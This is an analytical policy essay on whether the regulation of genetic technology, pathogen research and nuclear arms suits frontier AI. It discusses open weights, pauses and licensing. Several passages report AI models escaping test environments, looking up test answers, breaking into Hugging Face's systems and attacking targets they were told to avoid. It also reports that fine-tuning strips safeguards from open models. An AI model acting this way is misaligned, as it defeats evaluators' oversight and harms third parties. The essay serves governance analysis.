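Doudna describes somatic editing as carrying a risk "to that person", the patient, who can consent beforehand and be examined afterwards. With AI, the person harmed may never have used the product. Similarly, the essay *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* contrasts pathogens, which attack human bodies that researchers have long studied, with AI, which can cause harm through computer systems, infrastructure, courts and the economy. A patient whose operation is cancelled because a cyberattack has disabled the hospital's computers never consented to that risk. Consent forms and medical follow-up, which are central to gene therapy, would therefore protect few of the people whom AI puts at risk.

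Models also change faster than genetic regulators usually complete a review. All the authorities that approved Casgevy were judging the same treatment. K3.1 Pro, by contrast, is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent. K3 was already in use in August 2026, and K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October. A reviewer who spent the Cartagena Protocol's 270 days on K3 would have been assessing a model that Moonshot had already replaced. A licence for AI models therefore has to specify how much further training turns an approved model into a new one.

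### Why nobody can recall Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and through an interface for other companies. In early November it published the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They comprise 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55, just above the 53 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. No earlier model with open weights, or about to have them, had come so close to the top.

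A developer that hosts a model can look for misuse and cut customers off. It can also limit the number of requests or withdraw the model, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. It can do this because every request passes through its computers. When someone downloads the weights, requests to that copy go through the downloader's computers instead. If Moonshot deleted the file from Hugging Face, existing copies would still work, and their owners could pass them on. The owners also don't depend on American chips, because Huawei has announced support for running the model on its own hardware.

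Owners can also alter their copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have made thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so protective techniques can only make removing it more laborious. At the one point where it still had control, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The version it released solved 81 per cent of the hacking tasks, against 90.5 per cent for a version trained without those cuts. The reduction is modest, and someone with suitable data could try to train the missing skill back in.

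Not everyone who can download the file can use it, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore considers the risk of misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Those still include intelligence services and rich criminal groups. The risk also depends on what attackers could already get elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes judging a release by its "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Moonshot reports that an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same hacking test, so K3.1 Pro added little for this one skill. But judging each release this way can miss a large risk that builds up over many releases, each of which adds little.

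People often compare publishing a model's weights to making a heritable edit because both are permanent, but an edit spreads far more slowly, since it spreads only by reproduction. A person who carries one edited copy of a gene has an even chance of passing it on to each child, and a generation takes decades, so doctors could follow the first few families, as the commission of 2020 wanted. Published weights can reach thousands of computers within days, and the developer cannot trace what happens to them there. In another respect the edit is graver, because anyone can delete a file, whereas the edit is part of a human being who had no say in it. The case for a strict rule before the first heritable edit rests largely on what we owe that child and on how little anyone knows about the safety of the procedure. A drafter who borrows the rule for publishing weights needs to argue for it from the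 speed and number of the copies instead.

### Rivalry, and models that act on their own

States gave up little by prohibiting heritable editing, whereas frontier AI is already worth a great deal of money and may bring military advantage. Moonshot charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using American chips that it was not allowed to have. Any tool that relies on states holding back together, such as a pause or a treaty ban, has therefore faced a much easier test in genetics than it would in AI.

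AI models can now carry out tasks and find ways round obstacles to complete them, which has no counterpart in genetics. Edited cells divide and viruses mutate, but they do not pursue tasks. According to Constantin, K3 got out of its closed test environment in August and found the answers to the test online. A medicine cannot do this in a clinical trial. Regulators who rely on tests before approval would therefore have to make sure that an AI model has not got round the test.

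In another incident, in July, OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could carry out advanced cyberattacks, and the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents attacking targets that their instructions had put off limits. Because the models had not been released, a rule that applied only when a company sells or publishes a model would not have covered the incident.

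### Four genetic technologies, four different likenesses

"Genetic technology" covers several things, and each resembles AI in a different way. Therapy for one patient is most like a model that its developer hosts. Both have an identifiable supplier that an authority can order to stop. The hosted model is easier to withdraw, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once, while edited cells remain in the patients who have already received them. But the model also has many uses, which no regulator could test the way it tests a treatment for sickle-cell disease.

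Heritable editing resembles AI mainly in its politics. Both may affect people who had no part in the decision, and people have called for public agreement before either goes ahead.

**Released organisms** are the closest genetic parallel to open weights. Doudna worries that a genetically altered insect could spread and affect the environment in ways nobody intended. The Cartagena Protocol has the importing country decide before the first shipment. That timing suits open weights well, but leaving the decision to the importing country does not. A country can stop a modified seed at the border and keep its own fields free of it, but it gains almost nothing by refusing a set of weights if another country allows their publication, since its residents can download them anyway.

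**Dangerous pathogen research** has become the most popular of the four comparisons in recent months. Gain-of-function research alters an organism so that it gains some ability. The controversial experiments make a pathogen more harmful or more easily transmitted, often to learn how an outbreak might arise. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), an opinion piece by the former New York City politician Joe Borelli, calls incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face AI's own "lab leaks". The phrase is polemical, but the two fields are alike in that something can go badly wrong in the laboratory before there is a product to approve. Roberts, in *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, found another parallel in deliberately probing models for weaknesses and unknown abilities. Like virologists who enhance a virus, testers who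 do this bring out a danger in order to study it.

### What pathogen rules offer AI

Because the danger arises during development, pathogen rules offer a model for regulating that stage, which medicines law does not. IAPS's *Catching Bugs* treats the Federal Select Agent Program, the mainstay of American biosecurity regulation, as a precedent for licensing AI while it is still being developed. It also warns against copying the programme's reliance on checklists, which deal badly with risks that nobody has listed yet.

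American policy has since moved away from lists. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that a policy released in July replaces frameworks based on a limited list of pathogens with one based on the research's possible consequences. In the policy, the United States Government (2026) names seven outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, weakening the effect of a vaccine and recreating an extinct organism. Research gets no federal money if it seeks or is likely to achieve one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. The procedure for the rest is roughly as follows.

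1. The researcher states in writing whether the project could lead to any of the seven outcomes.
2. If it could, a review group at the institution helps to prepare a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
3. A single independent body reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said that there was no such risk.
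4. If funded work turns out to be dangerous after all, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report it can cost the researcher up to five years of federal funding for the life sciences.

A rule for AI could have much the same structure, with dangerous abilities in place of dangerous outcomes. It could cover any model that can break into a well-defended network, for instance, whatever its size and whoever built it. The dangerous abilities would be hard to define. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) criticises earlier American rules for asking scientists whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, a standard it considers too vague, and for leaving much of the review to the institutions themselves. A rule therefore needs to be more precise than a general description of harm without being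 as rigid as a list. This is somewhat easier for AI, because testers can measure certain abilities and a rule can set a threshold, as long as the model does not cheat on the tests.

The sanction is much harder to transfer. The ban is a condition of federal funding, and according to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, although ignoring them may count against a later application. Frontier AI companies do not depend on research grants, so a government that copied this policy would have little to withhold from them. The policy also leaves most purely computational work unrestricted, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity on the government's list of concerns or a proposal to make the agent. There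 is no international system to fall back on either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that uneven resources and enforcement capacity hold back efforts to harmonise national rules.

*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* points out that laboratory researchers generally accept safety protocols because the protocols protect them personally. An engineer who trains a dangerous AI model, by contrast, is not especially likely to be the first person it harms.

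Biologists themselves disagree about the rules. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), specialists warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The same objection would apply to an AI rule that stopped companies from testing for dangerous abilities by bringing them out, since the companies would then know less about their own models. Borelli wants mandatory incident reports and rules for models that companies use internally, but no ban of the kind imposed on virology. Specialists also disagree about which work is dangerous. Honigsbaum reports that when Anthropic's chief executive published examples of what he considered risky virus research done with the company's model Claude, the virologist Kristian Andersen dismissed many of them as "just basic research". An AI oversight body should expect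 similar disputes over every threshold.

### The same test applied to nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) applies this kind of test to a more famous comparison, reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of those also stress its limits. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Inspectors can track nuclear material more easily than software. States ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. Governments have not agreed about the dangers of AI as they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

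How much each difference matters depends on the governance tool. Nuclear inspection works because the material is physical and detectable. Software is neither, but advanced chips are physical and come from a small number of suppliers, so several of the works propose controlling the chips instead. Chips give off no radiation, however, and are harder to find than nuclear material. Publishing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. The nuclear comparison therefore can't be judged only on whether software is intangible or whether both technologies are dangerous.

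An international AI agreement could fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one of the works Hatz reviewed attributes this to a belief that it would make American dominance permanent. An AI agreement that froze the present ranking of companies and countries would invite the same suspicion. The history of gene therapy gives no warning of this problem, because no great power feared that another would use a licensing system to stay ahead.

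### No analogy, or part of one

One response to so many mismatches is that no analogy fits and AI needs its own design. Several works in Hatz's review hold that copying any single institution would be inappropriate, and *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* finds the differences "much more compelling" than the similarities. A misleading analogy can also do lasting damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how one can become entrenched, so that researchers keep producing data to fit it. For example, a committee that thinks of AI models as medicines will keep looking for a finished product to approve.

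But a design made specially for AI will still borrow from existing regulation. The Carnegie proposal, for example, starts from how AI companies work, and cites American law's centuries of regulating corporations in support.

The other reply is that partial analogies help if they are compared function by function. Hatz argues that a comparison can supply concepts, warn of what will fail and make bold proposals respectable enough to discuss, all without a close match. *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* also accepts comparison as a tool of analysis, despite its title. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) reports on a workshop with experts on six international institutions. After the workshop, the company decided to ask which functions AI needs instead of which institution was the best model. That is sensible, but it lets whoever lists the functions leave out inconvenient ones. Microsoft,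 which international rules would affect, lists risk management, common standards, scientific consensus and wider access, but not licences or a pause.

The first reply is right about whole institutions, because nobody could turn a medicines regulator or the Cartagena Protocol into an AI body just by changing the wording of its rules. The second reply is stronger for individual tools, provided that the drafter checks whether AI has the features each tool depends on. That check should include the tools that a company or government would prefer to leave out.

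| Feature | Genetic technology | Frontier AI | Tools that depend on the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Clinics and academic laboratories | A few very large companies, then anyone able to alter open weights | Pressure from journals and funders is weaker; inspecting developers is easier until they publish weights |
| What the rule covers | Often a treatment for one condition | A general tool with many uses | Product-by-product approval fits narrow systems better than general models |
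| How harm reaches people | Through a patient's body, descendants, the environment or infection | Through computers, institutions and other people's actions | Consent and medical follow-up protect few of those at risk |
| Speed of change | A therapy stays the same from one review to the next | Abilities can change greatly within months | Long reviews go out of date; approval must cover further training |
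| Whether anyone can undo a release | Supply can stop, but edits remain and some pass to children | Developers can switch off hosted models; nobody can recall open weights | Suspension and recall work for hosted models; for open weights, the decision must come before publication |
| Military and commercial value | Low so far for heritable editing | High | Pauses and treaty bans face much stronger resistance |
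| Acting on its own | No | Yes, in several incidents, including some before release | Tests need protection against cheating; rules must also cover development and internal use |

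## Deciding whether to copy the pause

Biologists have twice held back from genetic work, and people who recommend their example to AI companies often treat the two episodes as one. In 1974 they stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), and the next year agreed on terms for resuming. Since 2015 they have asked one another not to start pregnancies with edited embryos, and nobody has settled when that restraint should end. The 1974 pause is the more encouraging precedent, but it depended on conditions that hardly exist in AI.

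### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The scientists doing the experiments were the first to worry about them. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had dropped a plan to put material from an animal tumour virus into bacteria. Two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to find other scientists requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that can carry new genes into a bacterium. Researchers at a 1973 conference had also asked the American National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

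The committee met in April 1974 and published an open letter in the journal Science on 26 July. Its members asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One was making plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids. The committee advised caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria and asked for no limits on other research in the field. The deferral was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and an international conference would discuss both questions.

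Many scientists protested against the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first in the history of science and says that it was nevertheless "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so the phrase can only mean that no breach came to light.

The conference met for three and a half days in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Its purpose was to decide whether to lift the moratorium and on what conditions. About 150 scientists from several countries attended, along with lawyers and journalists. The organisers published the outcome that June as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

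The participants agreed that experiments with a higher estimated risk needed more physical and biological containment. Physical containment, meant to keep organisms inside the laboratory, ranged from ordinary good practice, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench, to air locks and showers. Biological containment meant working with bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive or spread outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits.

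The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into official guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the guidelines, but many followed them anyway. According to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* (2023), some scientists who had been at Asilomar told their universities that they now needed new secure facilities, so the rules also helped them get better laboratories. NIH later relaxed the guidelines as researchers gained experience without a serious accident.

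### Why it held, and what it left out

Only a small number of laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and they often had to ask one another for materials, which is how Berg learned what his colleagues were planning. Most of the laboratories depended on the same funder for their next grant. The list of deferred experiments was short enough for scientists to know whether a project was on it, and those with other projects lost nothing. A conference was also due within months, so scientists could delay an experiment without abandoning it.

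According to Quartz, Berg later wrote that most scientists in his field worked in public institutions, which allowed them to get together and voice their opinions. Most AI researchers, by contrast, work for private companies that compete with each other and keep their methods secret.

Critics of Asilomar object mainly to its agenda. The organisers set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings, and treated recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety. Most of the people deciding on the rules would also have to follow them. Berg's recollections partly support the critics. He observed that participants readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own, and one scientist at the meeting warned that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and legislation. In the meeting's defence, Berg noted that about 15 per cent of the participants came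 from the media, so the public could follow the discussion. However, the public had no vote in it.

The narrow agenda did make the pause easier to end, because better containment could address the fear that bacteria would escape. A pause in AI meant to protect jobs, or to stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, would have no technical solution of that kind.

Even a pause concerned only with safety would have trouble copying the Asilomar bargain, which let scientists do riskier work if they accepted stronger containment. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped from a locked testing environment, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the nearest equivalent of physical containment has already failed at a leading company. The counterpart of Asilomar's weakened bacteria would be a model without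 the dangerous ability, but Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills from K3.1 Pro removed only a small part of them.

### Heritable editing: a pause with no end date

David Baltimore, a member of Berg's group in 1974, also helped to organise the international summits on human genome editing. He and Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the third summit, look back on all three in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*.

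The organisers of the first summit, in 2015, stated that any clinical use of heritable editing would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was broad societal consensus on the proposed use. Even then, they said, it should go ahead only under regulatory oversight. They wanted the position revisited regularly as science and opinion changed. They asked scientists to avoid only clinical use, and they had no power over anyone who disagreed.

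When Baltimore and his colleagues arrived in Hong Kong for the second summit in November 2018, they learned that He Jiankui, an invited speaker, had edited embryos that had become twin girls. He had targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. In the interest of scientific openness, the organisers let him present his work to about 400 people in the hall and more than a million online. Baltimore then condemned the experiment and said that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

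In their closing statement, the organisers still called clinical use irresponsible "at this time", but they also said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. They wanted standards for laboratory evidence, checks on practitioners' competence and enforceable rules of professional conduct. At the third summit, in 2023, the organisers called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time".

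Baltimore and Lovell-Badge know of no further attempts at heritable editing after He's, though they point out that nobody can monitor the whole world. They are "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". They do claim that such statements give scientists guidance, and they say that the 2015 text helped the organisers respond when the news broke in Hong Kong. Their reluctance carries some weight because both men contributed to the statements and had good reason to praise them. Other possible explanations for the restraint include national laws, fear of punishment and the fact that the technique does not yet work safely.

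In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a firmer measure, a global moratorium on clinical uses of germline editing. It would not cover laboratory research or somatic therapy. Governments would publicly pledge to allow no such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country would keep the right to decide for itself, and could permit a particular use if it gave notice, joined an international discussion for perhaps two years, and concluded after an open evaluation that the use was justified and had wide support at home.

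In May 2025, the main professional societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry alliance called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Many of their members develop somatic treatments, which heritable editing would not replace. They could support a long halt with little loss to themselves, and they had a reason to, since a scandal over edited babies might damage their field. A pause in AI development, however, would require AI companies to stop their own work.

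### The strain in 2026

In June, a team led by the geneticist Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported editing human zygotes, which are embryos at the single-cell stage (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). The team edited two places in the genome using base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. They wanted to show that this method avoids the damage CRISPR had caused in earlier embryo experiments. No embryo led to a pregnancy.

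So the team did nothing that the summit organisers had called irresponsible. But Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, thinks Egli and his colleagues may have broken a "gentleman's agreement", and she called the study a gateway to editing embryos for enhancement. Scientific American likewise refers to an informal moratorium on using such tools to edit human embryos, with no exception for laboratory work. Eleven years after the first summit, specialists disagree about what the moratorium covers.

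Marchant expects the consensus against heritable editing to break down once editing looks safe, and Egli's study may bring that closer. Even a breach of the pause can make editing look safer. Some people took the birth of He's twins, with no reported health problems, as evidence that embryo editing is safe. Scientific American quotes Saha, a researcher who expects some people to read Egli's results the same way. Neither the twins' birth nor Egli's results show that an edited child would stay healthy for life.

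Companies have begun to prepare for the end of the pause. Nucleus Genomics, which screens embryos from fertility clinics, supports Egli's research. Undark (2026) reports that three startups were considering embryo editing for human pregnancies in 2025. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one founder, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics to pursue the same goal. Tie had told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency". Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin is testing its technique on cells in New York and hopes to prove that the potential benefits outweigh the risks. Its critics see the openness as part of the problem. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, asks in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*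 whether a bioethics institute that invited Tie to a public debate was making embryo editing look normal.

Origin has given investors a reason to want the pause to end, though it has not broken the pause by testing cells. The biologists of 1974 faced very little pressure from investors, while AI companies have had investors with a reason to oppose a pause from the start.

### From the 2023 letter to "pacing the frontier"

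In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

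Anthropic's Dario Amodei has a different objection to the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very useful, both because AI has begun to speed up the development of the next AI and because of the July incident at OpenAI. He worries that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

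Others in the industry had moved in the same direction over the summer. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* set out conditions under which the company expected to slow down or pause. OpenAI briefly stopped training its own models after the July incident, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, so a company can pause alone when its leaders are alarmed enough. On 28 July, according to Reuters, more than 1,100 employees of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, which would make it possible to slow down later.

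Amodei's essay goes further, but he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because it may be illegal.
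3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. All four companies had backed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the other three stopped short of helping to work out the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but later that month he agreed on the voluntary safety code with technology executives.

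In their 1974 letter, Berg and his colleagues named the experiments they wanted paused, which they had already stopped doing themselves. The AI leaders have agreed that progress should be slower, but have not said how much slower or which work would wait.

### Why each company waits for the other

A small example shows why public agreement changes so little. Suppose only two companies, A and B, build frontier AI, and each must choose whether to pause or continue. The numbers below are invented and combine profit, market position and the company's own share of the harm if things go wrong. In each cell, A's result comes first.

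| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A continues** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B pauses, A gets 6 by pausing and 8 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 3 by continuing. Either way, A does better by continuing, and so does B. So both continue and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios uses the same term for the position of the AI laboratories.

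Now suppose a funder that both companies depend on withholds support worth 4 points from any company that continues. A fine of the same size would have the same effect.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | -1, -1 |

Pausing is now better for A whatever B does, since A gets 6 instead of 4, or 1 instead of -1. The companies don't need to trust each other or become more public-spirited. In these tables, continuing is always worth 2 points more than pausing before any penalty, so the expected penalty only has to exceed 2. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a penalty of 4 has an expected value of 2, which is not enough. Weaker inspection therefore requires heavier penalties.

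The more there is to gain from continuing alone, the larger the expected penalty must be. If continuing alone were worth 14 points instead of 8, the expected penalty would have to exceed 8 points. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium might have published first, but risked losing grants and colleagues' respect. The potential gain in AI is far larger. Axios estimated in July that about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

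The companies may be less selfish than the first table assumes. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Taken at its word, the company would rather pause together than race ahead alone. Suppose both companies feel this way, so that continuing alone is worth only 5. Then each wants to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, a company should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. Good verification could give it that confidence without any penalty. A drafter cannot tell from public statements which set of numbers is closer to the truth, so it would be safer to plan for the one that needs penalties.

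Neither version includes companies beyond the reach of the funder or the law. If a third developer abroad kept going, and this reduced the value of a joint pause from 6 points each to 2, A and B would prefer racing, which gives them 3 each, to pausing together. They would then have good reason to lobby against the law. American companies and officials make this argument about China, and Anthropic itself warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up.

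### A private agreement could be illegal

Competitors could themselves try to change the payoffs by signing a contract with inspections and penalties, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm, but they condemn some kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause might well fall into this category. A promise to stop, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties would make a pause effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

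A court might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main antitrust statute. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient where the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages, even if the company would win in the end.

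The first lawsuit came on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the public exchange of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement, which began to form with the employees' statement in July. They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

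A complaint presents only one side's case, and essays and social media posts are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But the suit shows that companies can face legal costs before they have agreed on anything specific. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

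According to Felstead, most of the problem would disappear if a statute required developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. The statute could also supply the penalty that the two companies in the example needed. An international recommendation would do neither. Drafters of an AI pause should therefore have an international body coordinate national laws, rather than expect it to legitimize a private agreement among companies.

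### What the text of a pause has to contain

The genetic and AI proposals differ most in how precisely they define which work stops and how it resumes. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, is the most developed proposal for AI.

| Proposal | Activity that stops | Trigger | Duration | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Immediate | Not fixed, but with a conference planned | Hazards evaluated or spread prevented |
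| Summit statement, 2015 | Clinical use of heritable editing | Immediate | Not fixed | Safety, efficacy and broad societal consensus |
| Nature proposal, 2019 | Clinical use of heritable editing | Governments' pledges | Perhaps five years | National decision after notice and consultation |
| Cell and gene therapy societies, 2025 | Heritable editing | Immediate | Ten years | End of the term |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediate | At least six months | End of the term, with work on shared safety rules meanwhile |
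| *Coordinated Pausing* | Work on a model that fails a test, and on similar models | Failed test for dangerous abilities | Not fixed | Developers meet safety thresholds |

**The activity to be paused** is harder to define for AI than it was for Berg. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Somebody then has to choose the level and a test for it. A pause that covered only the training of new models would let companies keep improving old ones, as Moonshot did with K3. A pause on all training would also stop much of the safety research meant to be done during the pause. The text of the pause should list both permitted and forbidden work, and specify whether a company may keep using an unreleased model internally.

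**The trigger** for a pause can be a date or an event. In *Coordinated Pausing*, it is a model failing a test for dangerous abilities. The model's developer then stops work on it, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. They investigate the problem and resume when they have met the agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test and stop. But a company that expects a bad result to halt its work has a reason not to test thoroughly. Outsiders should therefore run or at least observe the tests, which is a good argument for the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes.

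**The duration** of a pause should depend on the work planned for it. Ten years may suit heritable editing, where researchers would need to follow children as they grow. In AI, several new models appear in even six months, and a long pause gives companies outside the agreement more time to catch up. A fixed term is easy to verify, but it can run out before anyone has solved the problem. If the pause instead depends on a condition with no date, it can last indefinitely, as the summit organisers' pause has. A drafter can set both a condition and a date on which somebody must decide whether developers have met it.

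**Ending the pause** also requires a named decision-maker, and Anthropic lists "who adjudicates" among the things a credible pause must specify. The scientists at Asilomar could settle the terms themselves, and NIH then wrote them into its grant conditions. Nobody is responsible for certifying that heritable editing has met the conditions set in 2015. The UN is an obvious candidate to make the decision for AI, but it does not control the companies. Nighat Dad, a former member of its scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. One workable arrangement would have an international panel report on whether developers had met the conditions and leave national regulators to lift the pause.

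The text has to provide for the panel failing to agree by the review date. If the pause then continues, any member that can block agreement can prolong it, perhaps to hold back a rival. If the pause lapses, a company that wants to resume only has to keep the panel divided until the deadline.

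## Deciding whether to copy approval before use

A pause ends when somebody decides that the work is safe enough to resume. Under an authorisation system, a regulator makes that decision for every product. People who want such a system for AI usually have medicine in mind. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that in October one of the researchers known as the "godfathers of AI" wrote in the Financial Times that AI should be approached like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Copying medicine would mean more than adding a test before release, because a medicines regulator is involved from the first human trial until many years after the first sale.

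### How Casgevy reached patients

Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease, is a good example of the approval process because the FDA published its reasons for approving it. In sickle-cell disease, misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels, causing attacks of severe pain and damaging organs. Hospital staff collect some of the patient's blood-forming stem cells, and the manufacturer edits them with CRISPR so that they produce fetal haemoglobin, which keeps red cells from deforming. The patient then has high-dose chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow and receives the edited cells in a single infusion.

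The company behind it, Vertex, went through these steps in the United States:

1. **Laboratory and animal evidence.** The main worry was that CRISPR might cut DNA in the wrong place. The FDA's draft guidance did not specify how many donors' cells a company should test for this, according to Citeline's *Vertex’s Exa-Cel Off-Target Analyses Set Early Bar For Other Genome Editing Products*. Vertex chose its own methods, and an advisory committee later found them adequate.
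2. **Permission for a trial.** Vertex applied to the FDA in April 2018.
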